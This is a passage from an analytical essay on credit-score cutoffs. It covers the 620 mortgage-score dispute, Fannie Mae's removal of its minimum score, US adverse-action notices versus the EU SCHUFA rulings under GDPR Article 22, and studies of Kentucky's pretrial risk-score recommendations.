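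Defaults jumped at both cutoffs, but the share of loans sold hardly changed. The jumbo loans included 1,530 at a score of 619 and 3,238 at 620. For the smaller loans, interest rates rose by only about 0.06 percentage points at 620, so lenders charged very little for the extra risk.

Keys and his co-authors replied that this analysis mixed two separate markets. They argued that only private investors used the 620 rule, and only for low-documentation loans, so adding loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac hid the effect. Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, answered that 18% of the smaller loans in their sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They added that asking for less documentation is itself a form of lax screening, and that the share of low-documentation loans jumps at 620. Studying only those loans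 therefore selects cases by the behaviour under investigation. This overlap between buyers also makes it hard to treat subprime as a wholly separate circuit, as Poon tends to do.

The dispute also concerns laws against predatory lending that Georgia and New Jersey passed in 2002 and 2003. Keys and colleagues found that the jump in the number of loans at 620 shrank while the laws were strictly enforced and returned soon afterwards. They took this as evidence that securitisation caused the jump, because the laws had made risky loans harder to sell. Bubb and Kaufman object that the laws also aimed to reduce defaults directly, for example by requiring counselling for some borrowers. They also found no effect of the laws on the share of loans sold.

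In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) returned to the question with data that included loans banks had kept. They maintained that securitisation weakened screening of low-documentation subprime loans because lenders sold more of them and sold them faster. Bubb and Kaufman had found no meaningful change at 620 in how long sales took, and they thought the effects in the earlier reply were implausibly large. At one lender, the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 percentage points from a base above 90%, while the default rate rose by 10 points from about 12%.

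Bubb and Kaufman have the better explanation of the cutoff. The letters and the software gave lenders a direct reason to change their behaviour at 620, and the jump was already present in loans from 1997 to 2000. It kept growing until at least 2010, though the private market for mortgage securities had collapsed in 2008. Securitisation may still have made lenders careless in general, but comparing loans at 619 with loans at 620 is a poor way to test this.

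Both sides agree that lenders were less careful with low-documentation applicants above the 620 cutoff than with those below it, but they disagree about why.

### The case for scoring

The strongest argument for credit scores is that they identified risks that underwriters had missed. American Banker reported that Fannie Mae had found loans with particularly low scores made up a small fraction of all loans but about half of all defaults. It put loans with scores below 620 at about 1% of a typical portfolio. If the two figures describe the same loans, a loan below 620 was about 100 times as likely to default as one above it. Because lenders had rarely used scores for mortgages until then, most of these borrowers must have passed a traditional review.

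The figures came from companies with a stake in scoring, and they cover only people whom lenders had accepted, so they can't show how many good applicants the old method refused. But the Federal Reserve also endorsed scoring, and its analysts called mortgage credit scores "a predictor of loan performance", according to American Banker's *Fed Gives a Boost to Credit Scoring in Home Loans*. This evidence doesn't justify a sharp line at 620, because borrowers at 619 are almost the same as those at 620, even if borrowers below 620 are far riskier as a group.

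Ann Schnare, a senior vice president at Freddie Mac, made a broader case for statistical models in American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*. She argued that traditional guidelines did not let underwriters properly weigh one factor against another or identify when several modest risks together made a loan unsafe, and that a model could do both. She also expected lower costs to widen access, and said that cutting the up-front cost of a mortgage by $400 would raise the number of African Americans who qualified by 8%. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Credit Scoring Overview* also describes automated underwriting as a way to bring prime loans to people who previously could not get them.

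These are forecasts and claims by supporters. Schnare did not compare how many of the same applicants the software and human underwriters would each approve, and judging whether automation widened access requires that comparison.

Critics worried from the start that scoring would lead to more refusals of minority applicants. Fair Isaac answered that its formula did not use race or income. Schnare said that Loan Prospector predicted repayment equally well for African American, Hispanic and white borrowers and at every level of income. If so, that is an important advantage over an underwriter's personal judgment, which offers no such guarantee. But equally accurate prediction doesn't imply equal approval rates. If 10% of one group and 25% of another score below 620, applicants in the second group go to manual review two and a half times as often, even if the score is perfectly calibrated. Manual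 review then exposes the applicants whose loans are most in doubt to the personal judgment that scoring was supposed to limit.

Schnare's argument about weighing factors together is convincing, but it is also an argument against a minimum score. If a model can weigh a large down payment against a weak credit record, there is no need for a rule that excludes applicants with scores below 620.

### The end of the automated minimum

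Fannie Mae eventually accepted that reasoning. Its *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025), issued on 5 November, ended the 620 minimum for new loan files created in Desktop Underwriter from 16 November. Until then, a single borrower had needed a score of at least 620, and joint borrowers an average of at least 620. The software would instead rely on "its own comprehensive analysis of risk factors". Freddie Mac had made a similar change earlier in the year, according to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025).

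Bill Pulte, the federal housing finance director, called the removal of the minimum score a big deal for consumers but a "small or nothing deal for underwriting", according to Mortgage Professional America's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans*. His point about underwriting is plausible because Fannie Mae had changed Desktop Underwriter in 2000 to calculate its own risk rating from the underlying credit records, so the software could already distinguish a risky applicant with a score of 600 from a safer one. National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update* describes the replacement as a minimum credit risk standard within the software. An applicant with a low score can now pass if the rest of the file is strong, but a bad credit record still counts.

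Several other barriers remained. The change covers only loans submitted to Desktop Underwriter, so it did not remove the minimums for manual underwriting. This is odd because manual review was originally supposed to give an applicant with a score of 610 fair consideration. The announcement also did not change score-based pricing, so borrowers with lower scores can still pay more. A lender can also set its own minimum score, even if Fannie Mae would buy loans below it. Pennymac's *Fannie Mae Minimum Credit Score Updates*, a notice from a large mortgage company about the new rules, still requires a score of at least 620 for RefiNow, a Fannie Mae refinancing programme.

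Applicants also lost a single score to aim for. Someone with a score of 612 used to know they were eight points short. Under a combined risk standard, a refused applicant has to rely on the reasons the lender must give.

Lenders that keep a floor of 620 now also have to decide which score it applies to. Since 9 September 2026, all lenders approved by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have been able to use VantageScore 4.0 instead of the classic FICO score, according to *Credit Scores*, a page by the two companies' regulator, FHFA. The same person can score differently under the two models, and a 620 may not indicate the same risk in both.

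Lenders may still use the 620 cutoff even though the rule has been removed, since they used it for years before it became a rule. The method both research teams used could show whether they have stopped. If they have, the number of new loans should no longer jump between scores of 619 and 620.

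## Legal duties on credit scores in the United States and the European Union

A US lender may refuse an applicant solely because of a credit score, as long as it explains the refusal and does not discriminate. The applicant can then dispute the data behind the score. EU law, by contrast, restricts fully automated decisions. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision, even though only the bank can refuse the loan. The ruling brought the agency's scoring under those restrictions.

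### The adverse action notice

Two US laws determine what lenders must tell applicants they refuse. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, entitles applicants to the specific reasons for a refusal. The lender must notify them of the refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses credit wholly or partly because of a credit report must also disclose the score it used, the main factors that lowered it and the agency that supplied the report. Lenders usually combine all this in one adverse action notice.

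Under the federal rules, a lender cannot tell a rejected applicant only that they failed to reach a qualifying score, because that reason is not specific enough. The official commentary allows lenders that use a scorecard to find the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, then reporting the largest shortfalls.

Suppose a lender requires 620 points and an applicant has 612.

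| Factor (invented scorecard) | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 200 | 225 | −25 |
| Card balances relative to limits | 150 | 165 | −15 |
| Length of credit history | 120 | 108 | +12 |
| Recent applications for credit | 142 | 124 | +18 |
| Total | 612 | 622 | −10 |

The notice to this applicant would contain:

- the refusal and its two main reasons, late payments and high card balances
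- the score of 612, its date, the range of possible scores and the key factors that lowered it
- the credit agency's name and contact details, with a statement that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it
- the right to a free copy of the credit report within 60 days, and to dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete
- a statement that the law bans discrimination in lending, with the name of the lender's regulator

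The lender need not state the cutoff in the notice. The applicant doesn't learn that she was eight points short, or that paying down her cards might have been enough. Someone with a score of 540 could receive the same two reasons. A lender that treats 620 as an absolute minimum and one that weighs every application as a whole could send identical notices, so the notices are of little use for detecting hardening.

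It is more useful for finding errors. In a study the Federal Trade Commission reported in 2012, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with expert help. About 26% of them found and disputed at least one potentially important error, and 21% got a report changed. As a result, 13% of all participants had a change in their credit score, and about 5% moved into a better risk category. If the same rates held among refused applicants, a dispute could change the outcome for some, but most would gain nothing because their data were accurate.

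There is less evidence on whether notices help people with accurate files. In an experiment with more than 400,000 student-loan customers, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman found that emails prompting people to look at their FICO score slightly reduced late payments. But those customers had not just been refused credit, and the emails did not list reasons for a refusal.

In 2025, US policy changes affected the rules around the notice more than the notice itself. In July a federal court in Texas, with the agreement of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, struck down the Bureau's rule that would have kept medical debts out of the reports lenders use. In November the Bureau proposed to stop treating neutral lending policies as discriminatory just because their effects are unequal. Under that proposal, an applicant could still learn why she scored 612, but she would find it harder to argue that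 the cutoff unfairly excluded people like her.

### A refused loan in Germany

US notices routinely state that the agency did not make the decision. In Germany, the credit agency SCHUFA used the same point as a defence. SCHUFA is a private company with data on more than 68 million people, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Banks, landlords and phone companies buy its scores.

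The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, concerns a woman who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase data she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but would not disclose the factors it had used or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

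Her score was 85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). If the score is calibrated, about 14 in 100 people who have it will fail to meet their payments. SCHUFA was right that it had not decided whether the bank should accept that risk.

The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applied to the score. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

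The CJEU found that the case met all three conditions. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that software produced the score automatically. The effect on the applicant was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans "in almost all cases". The CJEU therefore held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score and a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

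The CJEU was also concerned that applicants would be left with a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because banks generally don't have the details. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) compares this to ping-pong, with the bank sending the applicant to SCHUFA and SCHUFA sending her back. This is a convincing reason to make SCHUFA explain its score, but a less convincing reason to call the score a decision, since a legislature could require an explanation without doing that. According to Verfassungsblog, US law already requires credit agencies to disclose scores and their key factors to consumers for a reasonable fee, regardless of how lenders use them.

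### What Article 22 requires

The ruling did not ban credit scoring. Article 22 prohibits purely automated decisions in principle, whether or not the person affected objects, but it allows them in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract
- EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented

If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can at least ask for human intervention, state their case and contest the result. The CJEU held that a national law authorising such decisions must provide the same rights. Such a law must also require sound statistical methods and measures to limit errors and prevent discrimination. People are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

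Germany had a law on scoring, but it regulated the *use* of scores, and the Wiesbaden court doubted that it authorised SCHUFA to produce them. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether it did. If the law was inadequate and no other exception applied, SCHUFA was breaking EU law every time it produced a score on which a lender would rely heavily.

The right to human intervention is also awkward to apply when one company calculates the score and another decides on the loan. A SCHUFA employee can correct an entry and recalculate the score but cannot approve the loan, while the bank employee who can approve it may not know why the score is low.

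### How strong is "strongly"?

The judgment describes the necessary influence in several ways: the lender "draws strongly" on the score, the score plays "a determining role", or a poor score leads to refusal in almost all cases. It gives no percentage, and a score can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications and 100 of the applicants score below its cutoff. It refuses 97 of those, and it refuses 270 (30%) of the other 900 for reasons such as low income. A poor score almost always leads to refusal, so the bank seems to meet the CJEU's test. But only 97 of its 367 refusals went to people with poor scores, and it might have refused about 30 of those people anyway. If so, the score changed the outcome in about 67 cases, fewer than one in five refusals.

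SCHUFA could therefore be right that its score is generally not the only decisive factor for its customers, as it said in a statement reported by Aussiedlerbote. The bank in the example also considers income, but only for people who pass the cutoff, and it rejects everyone else based on the score alone.

According to Verfassungsblog, the same score counts as a decision at a bank that uses it as a strict cutoff but not at one that treats it as one factor among many. This creates a difficulty for SCHUFA, which has to meet some of its duties to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know how the recipient will use the score.

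German courts disagreed about what a consumer had to prove. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes the disagreement up to 2025.

| Court | What it accepted or required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leipzig, May 2024 | An abstract risk that the score would be decisive | Banned automated scoring of the claimant |
| Munich (higher court), February 2025 | Concrete proof that the score determined the particular decision | Claim failed |
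| Bamberg, March 2025 | The score's commercial use, and letters from banks | Banned purely automated scoring of the claimant; €1,000 in damages |
| Bayreuth, April 2025 | A presumption that SCHUFA could rebut but did not | €3,000 in damages for several violations |
| Nuremberg (higher court), June 2025 | Concrete proof that the score determined the particular decision | Claim failed |

SCHUFA said it would appeal against the rulings from Leipzig, Bamberg and Bayreuth.

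The higher courts relied partly on banking rules that require lenders to consider income, collateral and other assets, which suggests that the score does not decide alone. This argument is weak when the bank has refused the loan. The version of these rules that Germany published in its official law gazette in May 2026 (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) requires a thorough check before a bank enters into a loan agreement, and allows the bank to lend only if repayment is likely. A bank that approved people on the score alone would break that rule, but one that refused everyone below a cutoff without checking anything else might not, because it would never enter into an agreement with them.

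### Who has to prove it

Germany's Federal Court of Justice, its highest civil court, settled part of the dispute on 21 October 2026. Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it had calculated their scores, and a higher court in Dresden had ordered the agency to disclose more, including how it weighted the criteria. According to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), the Federal Court set those orders aside because the Dresden court had not established that the scores had determined anyone's contract. The Federal Court sent the cases back to Dresden to settle that question.

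Consumers have to prove that a score was decisive, but the Federal Court made this much easier. If they show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time, the court presumes that the score was decisive. SCHUFA can rebut the presumption, according to *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner*, an article on a German advice site.

At the bank in the example, the presumption would cover all 367 refusals if SCHUFA had sent a score for each applicant, though the score changed the outcome in only about 67. The presumption only requires SCHUFA to explain a score in these cases, which makes its apparent weakness as a rule of evidence easier to accept. Under the expected-cost rule from the first section, requiring an explanation at odds of about 67 to 300 makes sense if wrongly withholding one is at least four and a half times as bad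 as wrongly requiring one. That seems reasonable, since an explanation is little burden to SCHUFA and a consumer can hardly contest a score without one. The same presumption would be harder to defend as grounds for damages or a ban on scoring.

The court also found SCHUFA's replies from 2023 inadequate. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil*, these consisted of tables of scores, rating levels and probabilities, with references to further information online. People who have not suffered a refusal or other disadvantage cannot rely on the ruling to find out how SCHUFA weighted their data. Hubrig, a Berlin lawyer, criticises this limit because it lets people examine the system only after it has harmed them.

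### Token human involvement

Noguera (2024) writes in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* that before the SCHUFA judgment, companies generally believed Article 22 did not apply if a person took the last step. She also writes that a bank employee made the final decision in the SCHUFA case. The judgment doesn't mention an employee, so the CJEU did not directly rule on whether a human signature is enough to keep a decision outside Article 22.

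Its reasoning still means that a token signature from a bank employee doesn't take a decision outside the rule when the score comes from an outside agency. The score itself is the automated decision, and SCHUFA has made it before the employee opens the file. Her review matters only if it changes how often a poor score leads to refusal. If she approves three of every 100 applicants with poor scores, the score still determines the outcome "in almost all cases", but it probably doesn't if she approves 40.

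This test is based on results, which makes it better than one based only on whether a person was present. But a court would need figures from the bank to apply it properly. PayTechLaw advises lenders that don't want the score to play a determining role to show that they assess the application as a whole. It also suggests that documented human involvement can help, though a bank could produce such documents without changing any decisions.

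The judgment may also offer less protection when one institution both calculates the score and acts on it. The CJEU's argument about a gap in protection concerned three parties, where one company held the explanation for the score and another made the decision. A bank that builds its own score and has an employee approve each refusal can't claim to lack the details, but it can still argue that a person made the decision.

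### What counts as an explanation

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result.

A complex formula alone does not meet this standard. An agency can instead explain how the result would have differed if the person's data had been different. It cannot refuse to explain simply by claiming a trade secret, because an authority or court has to weigh that claim against the person's right to know. vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, notes that the court did not specify which information an explanation must include.

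In an explanation of this kind, the agency could tell the applicant with 612 points that she would have had 625 if her card balances had been half as large. The US notice leaves this information out. She would still need the lender's cutoff to learn whether 625 would have been enough.

The Wiesbaden court later applied these principles to the woman whose case had started the dispute, and who had complained to the data protection authority in October 2018. PPC Land reports that the court found SCHUFA's explanation of the 85.96% score inadequate and required the authority to enforce her right to a meaningful explanation.

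### SCHUFA's new score

On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a score that consumers can calculate themselves. It uses 12 criteria instead of about 250 and runs from 0 to 999 points. Huertas gives the points for payment problems:

| Payment record | Points |
|---|---|
| No payment problems | 264 |
| Problem just resolved | 100 |
| One year after it was resolved | 135 |
| Two years after it was resolved | 152 |
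| Problem still unresolved | SCHUFA calculates no score |

Someone who has just settled an overdue debt can see that it lowers their score by 164 points and will still lower it by 112 points after two years. This is close to the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested. Consumers also now see the same score as companies. Previously, SCHUFA showed them a general score while selling different ones to six industries.

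SCHUFA describes the reform as voluntary, although the CJEU's rulings had made its earlier secrecy hard to defend. It says the new score predicts well and that tests by its customers confirm this. Independent figures would be more convincing, because dropping more than 200 pieces of data could make the score less accurate. SCHUFA expects 83% of consumers to stay in the same score class, 9% to move up and 8% to move down.

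The new score is easier to understand, but a bank can apply a strict cutoff to it as easily as to an opaque one. Only about a quarter of the companies that bought the old industry scores had switched by March 2026, and both versions will remain available until the end of 2028.

Hubrig doubts that the published criteria justify much trust in SCHUFA. She cites reports from July 2026 by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that the company kept an archive of millions of outdated records to develop its models and did not tell people about it when they asked for their data. SCHUFA said it needed the records to develop its methods scientifically and announced in October that it would disclose them on request.

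### The new German law

The German government proposed a new legal basis for scoring in 2024, but the bill stalled when the governing coalition collapsed. Parliament later amended the data protection act as part of a law on consumer credit that takes effect on 20 November 2026. Bitkom (2026), a trade association for the digital industry, supported the aim of giving companies legal certainty after the SCHUFA judgment, but objected that a draft banned all use of address data. The previous law had banned only scores based solely on address data.

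Commentators disagree about how much the amendment will help consumers. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that the law requires SCHUFA to explain its methods even if no loan or tenancy was refused. Hubrig expects little change because she thinks the new provision follows the GDPR closely and so keeps the condition that the score must have been decisive. German courts will probably have to resolve this.

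The same law gives German applicants something like an adverse action notice. A lender that refuses credit because of a database search must tell the applicant the result immediately and free of charge, according to the standard information form in the Bundesgesetzblatt. The underlying EU directive also gives consumers a right to a clear explanation from the lender after an automated credit check (vzbv, 2024). The new rules cover loans under €200, which iff, a financial research institute in Hamburg, considers their most important change (iff, 2026). Lenders are unlikely to pay for careful human review of such small loans, so these may be the loans most likely to be decided by a score alone.

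### Notice or restriction

The US duty has a low threshold and a limited remedy, while Article 22 has a higher threshold and a stronger remedy.

| | US credit laws | Article 22 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The credit report contributed to the refusal | The lender drew strongly on the score |
| May the score decide alone? | Yes | Only under an exception, with safeguards |
| What the applicant can challenge | The data | The data and the decision |

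The low threshold has a large practical advantage because a US applicant receives the notice without asking for it, and nobody has to establish how much the score mattered. The four people who questioned SCHUFA in 2023 were still waiting in October 2026 for a court to decide whether their scores had mattered enough.

Article 22 offers more than US law does to people whose files are accurate but misleading. Suppose an applicant missed three payments while she was in hospital and has paid on time ever since. She has nothing to correct in her credit report, so the US right to dispute errors doesn't help her. A US lender can choose to reconsider but doesn't have to. Under Article 22 she can ask a person to consider the hospital stay, though this will help only if that person is able and willing to depart from the score.

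Banning a credit score may not help a consumer. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating a complainant's score for use in automated decisions unless the complainant consented, according to datenschutz notizen. If companies are reluctant to deal with people who have no score, a consumer may have to consent to scoring to get a contract.

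## Pretrial scores and recommendations in Kentucky

Kentucky's judges never followed their risk score as closely as German banks seem to have followed SCHUFA's. From June 2011, state law recommended release without money bail for about 90% of the defendants whose bail judges set. Over the next two years, judges still required money or detained the defendant in roughly half of those cases. But the recommendation changed many decisions, even though judges already had access to the same risk information before it was introduced.

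### The bail decision and the points

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides on what conditions the person may leave jail before trial. Under the law, bail is meant to be no higher than needed to ensure that the person appears in court and to protect the public. Judges often require money, and people who can't pay stay in jail. Kentucky banned commercial bail bonds in 1976, so defendants there can't pay a company to post bail for them.

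Kentucky judges make most bail decisions by telephone. A pretrial officer, who works for the courts, interviews the arrested person, calculates a risk score and presents the case to a judge within 24 hours of booking. The officer describes the charges, the police account of the incident and the risk. The judge, who is elected, decides within a few minutes, without seeing the defendant and before any prosecutor has reviewed the charges.

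Albright reproduces the checklist that officers used from 18 March 2011. It had 12 yes-or-no questions:

| Answer that adds points | Points |
|---|---|
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address for the past 12 months | 2 |
| Active warrant for missing court, or an earlier missed date in a felony or misdemeanour case | 2 |
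| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| Earlier missed court date for a criminal traffic offence | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier conviction for a violent crime | 1 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A total of 0 to 5 points was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Officers told judges the risk level but not the points.

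A man with a pending case, a missed court date, and earlier convictions for a misdemeanour and a felony scored 12 points, which was moderate risk. If the officer couldn't verify his address, he scored 14 and was high risk. At least five people, reached through the defendant's mobile phone, had to confirm where he lived, so his risk level could depend on who answered. Under the weights Kentucky had used until that March, the same man without a verified address would have scored 12 and been moderate risk, as long as someone was willing to come to court with him or sign a bond.

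### What House Bill 463 changed

Kentucky's incarcerated population grew a lot between 2000 and 2010, and the legislature responded with House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011. The bill required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. It also set a recommendation for everyone at low or moderate risk, using a cutoff of 14 points, but made none for people at high risk. Officers calculated the score the same way as before.

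Judges had been releasing people without money bail in only 32% of cases, so following the recommendation would have made them far more lenient.

### A rise that faded

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, was the first to study the reform, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She used an interrupted time series, a method of tracking an outcome over a long period to check whether it jumps or changes direction when a policy begins. According to The Intercept (2020), her main finding was that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, and by more among those at low or moderate risk.

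The number of people who left jail because of the reform must have been smaller than the number of additional releases without money bail, since some of those people would have posted bail. If 40% of people given money bail post it, then of 13 additional people released without it per 100 arrests, about eight would otherwise have stayed in jail and the other five would have paid to get out.

By the start of 2016 more than half of the initial effect had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. Ashley Spalding of the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, a research group that favours bail reform, had also noticed judges overriding the assessments. But habit may not fully explain the decline, because Kentucky had replaced its checklist in July 2013 with the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine factors. The Kentucky Center for Economic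 Policy's *Pretrial Bills in 2022 Kentucky General Assembly Are a Mixed Bag* (2022) puts release without financial conditions at 40% of cases in 2018. That is higher than the 32% before the reform, but the two figures may not cover the same kinds of cases.

The response also differed from place to place. Stevenson found that judges who saw more white defendants became more lenient after the reform. When she accounted for circuit courts changing at different rates, she found no change in racial disparities.

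### The same prediction with a recommendation added

A before-and-after comparison of the whole reform can't show which part of it mattered. Albright isolates the effect of the recommendation using about 131,000 initial bail decisions made between 18 March 2011 and 30 June 2013, when officers used one version of the checklist throughout. Judges could hear that a defendant was "moderate risk" both before and after 8 June, but the label came with advice to release the person without money bail only after that date.

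One of her two designs, known as differences-in-differences, compares the change among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with the change among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Anything that made judges more lenient towards everyone, such as a full jail, would affect both groups and cancel out. Lenient decisions, meaning release without money bail, hardly changed for high-risk defendants. For low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, they rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, or about half. Since these defendants made up 90% of cases, the rise across all defendants would be about 13.5 points, close to Stevenson's 13.

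The rate of lenient decisions rose by between 10 and 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13. It rose 14.8 percentage points from 60% for defendants who scored 0, and 10.1 percentage points from 18% for those who scored 13, a much larger proportional increase.

The design assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. They did so before June, but the checklist had changed in March, so there were less than three months of data for checking this assumption.

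In her other design, Albright compared defendants on either side of the cutoff, as the mortgage studies did at 620. After June, those with 13 points received a recommendation and those with 14 did not. A simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading because judges also heard "moderate" for one and "high" for the other, and the share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction jumped from about 40% to about 60% at the same point. Both differences also existed before June, so Albright measured the jump in outcomes at the cutoff in each period and subtracted the earlier jump from the later one, a method called differences-in-discontinuities.

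| Extra lenient decisions just below the cutoff | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| After June 2011: recommendation, risk level and felony record | 13.7 |
| Before June 2011: risk level and felony record | 6.1 |
| Difference: recommendation alone | 7.6 |

Judges gave lenient decisions to 16% of defendants who scored 14 points, so an extra 7.6 percentage points is an increase of almost half. The estimate for the period before June is much noisier than the later one because the earlier period was so short.

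In these results, the recommendation strongly influenced judges, but they still largely made their own decisions. About 900 of every 1,000 cases now carried the recommendation. Among those 900, the number of lenient decisions rose from about 280 to about 415.

### Better information or cover against blame

Albright contrasts a theory about blame with the usual explanation that scores change decisions by telling people something new. If new information were the only reason, adding the recommendation should have had no effect, because judges already had the risk level and could infer the recommendation from it. Under the blame theory, the recommendation matters because it lets a judge share responsibility for a bad outcome with the legislature. Judges can be publicly proved wrong for releasing someone who is arrested again, but not for keeping someone in jail, because a detained person has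 no chance to show that they would have behaved.

A simplified version of her model shows how this works. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant released without money bail misses court or is rearrested, and *B* the blame the judge then faces. Let *d* be the chance that a defendant who is given money bail stays in jail, and *J* the cost to the judge of having detained them. A judge who wants to keep these costs down demands money when

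p > *d* × *J* / *B*.

With invented values of 50% for *d*, 3 for *J* and 10 for *B*, the judge demands money from anyone whose risk exceeds 15%. If the recommendation reduces the blame from 10 to 7, the cutoff rises to about 21%. A defendant with a 20% risk is now released without paying, even though the estimate of that risk hasn't changed. This rule resembles the expected-cost rule from the first section, except that the costs are the judge's and may differ from those borne by the defendant or the public.

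Albright gives examples of officials who seem to think this way. In New York City, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal over the low bail given to a man who later killed six people, partly because the bail was inconsistent with his risk assessment. The Milwaukee case suggests that judges could find it harder to reject a recommendation to detain than Kentucky's recommendation to release. Rejecting Kentucky's advice was the safer course for a judge's reputation, but a judge who releases a defendant against advice has nobody to share the blame with. Kentucky made no recommendations to detain, so researchers can't test this with its data.

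### Other explanations for the rise

The most obvious problem for Albright's argument is that House Bill 463 required judges to consider the risk level. Some judges may have first heard the level when they started getting the recommendation, in which case part of the effect would come from new information.

She checks this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. If few judges had consulted the levels before June, the jump in lenient decisions at this boundary should have grown sharply afterwards. It grew only from 6.7 to 8.3 points, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Dividing 6.7 by 8.3 suggests that judges had already been consulting the levels in about 81% of cases. Correcting for the other roughly 19% lowers the effect of the recommendation at the upper cutoff from 7.6 points to 6.2.

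She also looked at people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no risk points. The share of lenient decisions for this group rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%. This is probably her best evidence against the information theory, because a judge can tell that such a person is low risk without hearing the label.

The roughly 150-page bill made other changes too. It required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which would have changed the mix of people in jail. Albright left those offences out of her data.

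It is harder to rule out that judges learned something about the danger defendants posed, even though the scores hadn't changed. "Moderate" is a relative label with no probability attached, and a judge may have assumed that it meant a substantial danger. Learning that the legislature wanted these people released could have persuaded the judge that the danger was smaller. This explains little about the defendants with no points, but it could account for part of the rise among those with 10 or 12.

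A judge might also follow a recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because overriding it takes a little effort. Either reason would make leniency easier even if the judge gave no thought to blame. Albright's evidence that the recommendation made leniency easier is therefore stronger than her evidence that it did so by protecting judges' reputations. Her wording has shifted toward the broader claim. In the March 2024 version, she says the results are consistent with "reputational cover", while a revised abstract refers to "changing the cost of certain decisions".

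The revised abstract also lowers the effect for marginal cases from 50% to between 30% and 40%, and another version by Albright gives 40%. The corrected estimate of 6.2 percentage points, on a base of 16%, is a 39% increase, so these figures are compatible with the earlier analysis. As of December 2025, Albright was still revising the paper for a journal.

The blame theory also doesn't easily explain why the effect Stevenson found faded. The law continued to recommend release, so it should have kept protecting judges from blame. Perhaps judges learned that voters blamed them anyway, or many had complied at first because the law was new. Albright's data can't settle the question because they end in June 2013.

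### Equal scores and unequal results for Black and white defendants

In Kentucky, giving everyone with the same score the same recommendation made decisions less equal between Black and white defendants. Before June 2011, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient decisions at similar rates. Albright finds that the recommendation then raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. The gap appeared even between Black and white defendants with identical scores, but only at scores low enough to receive the recommendation.

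Most of the gap came from differences between judges. When Albright's analysis allowed for each judge responding differently to the reform, the gap shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. Judges whose caseloads had a Black share 10 percentage points higher increased their rate of lenient decisions by about 4 percentage points less.

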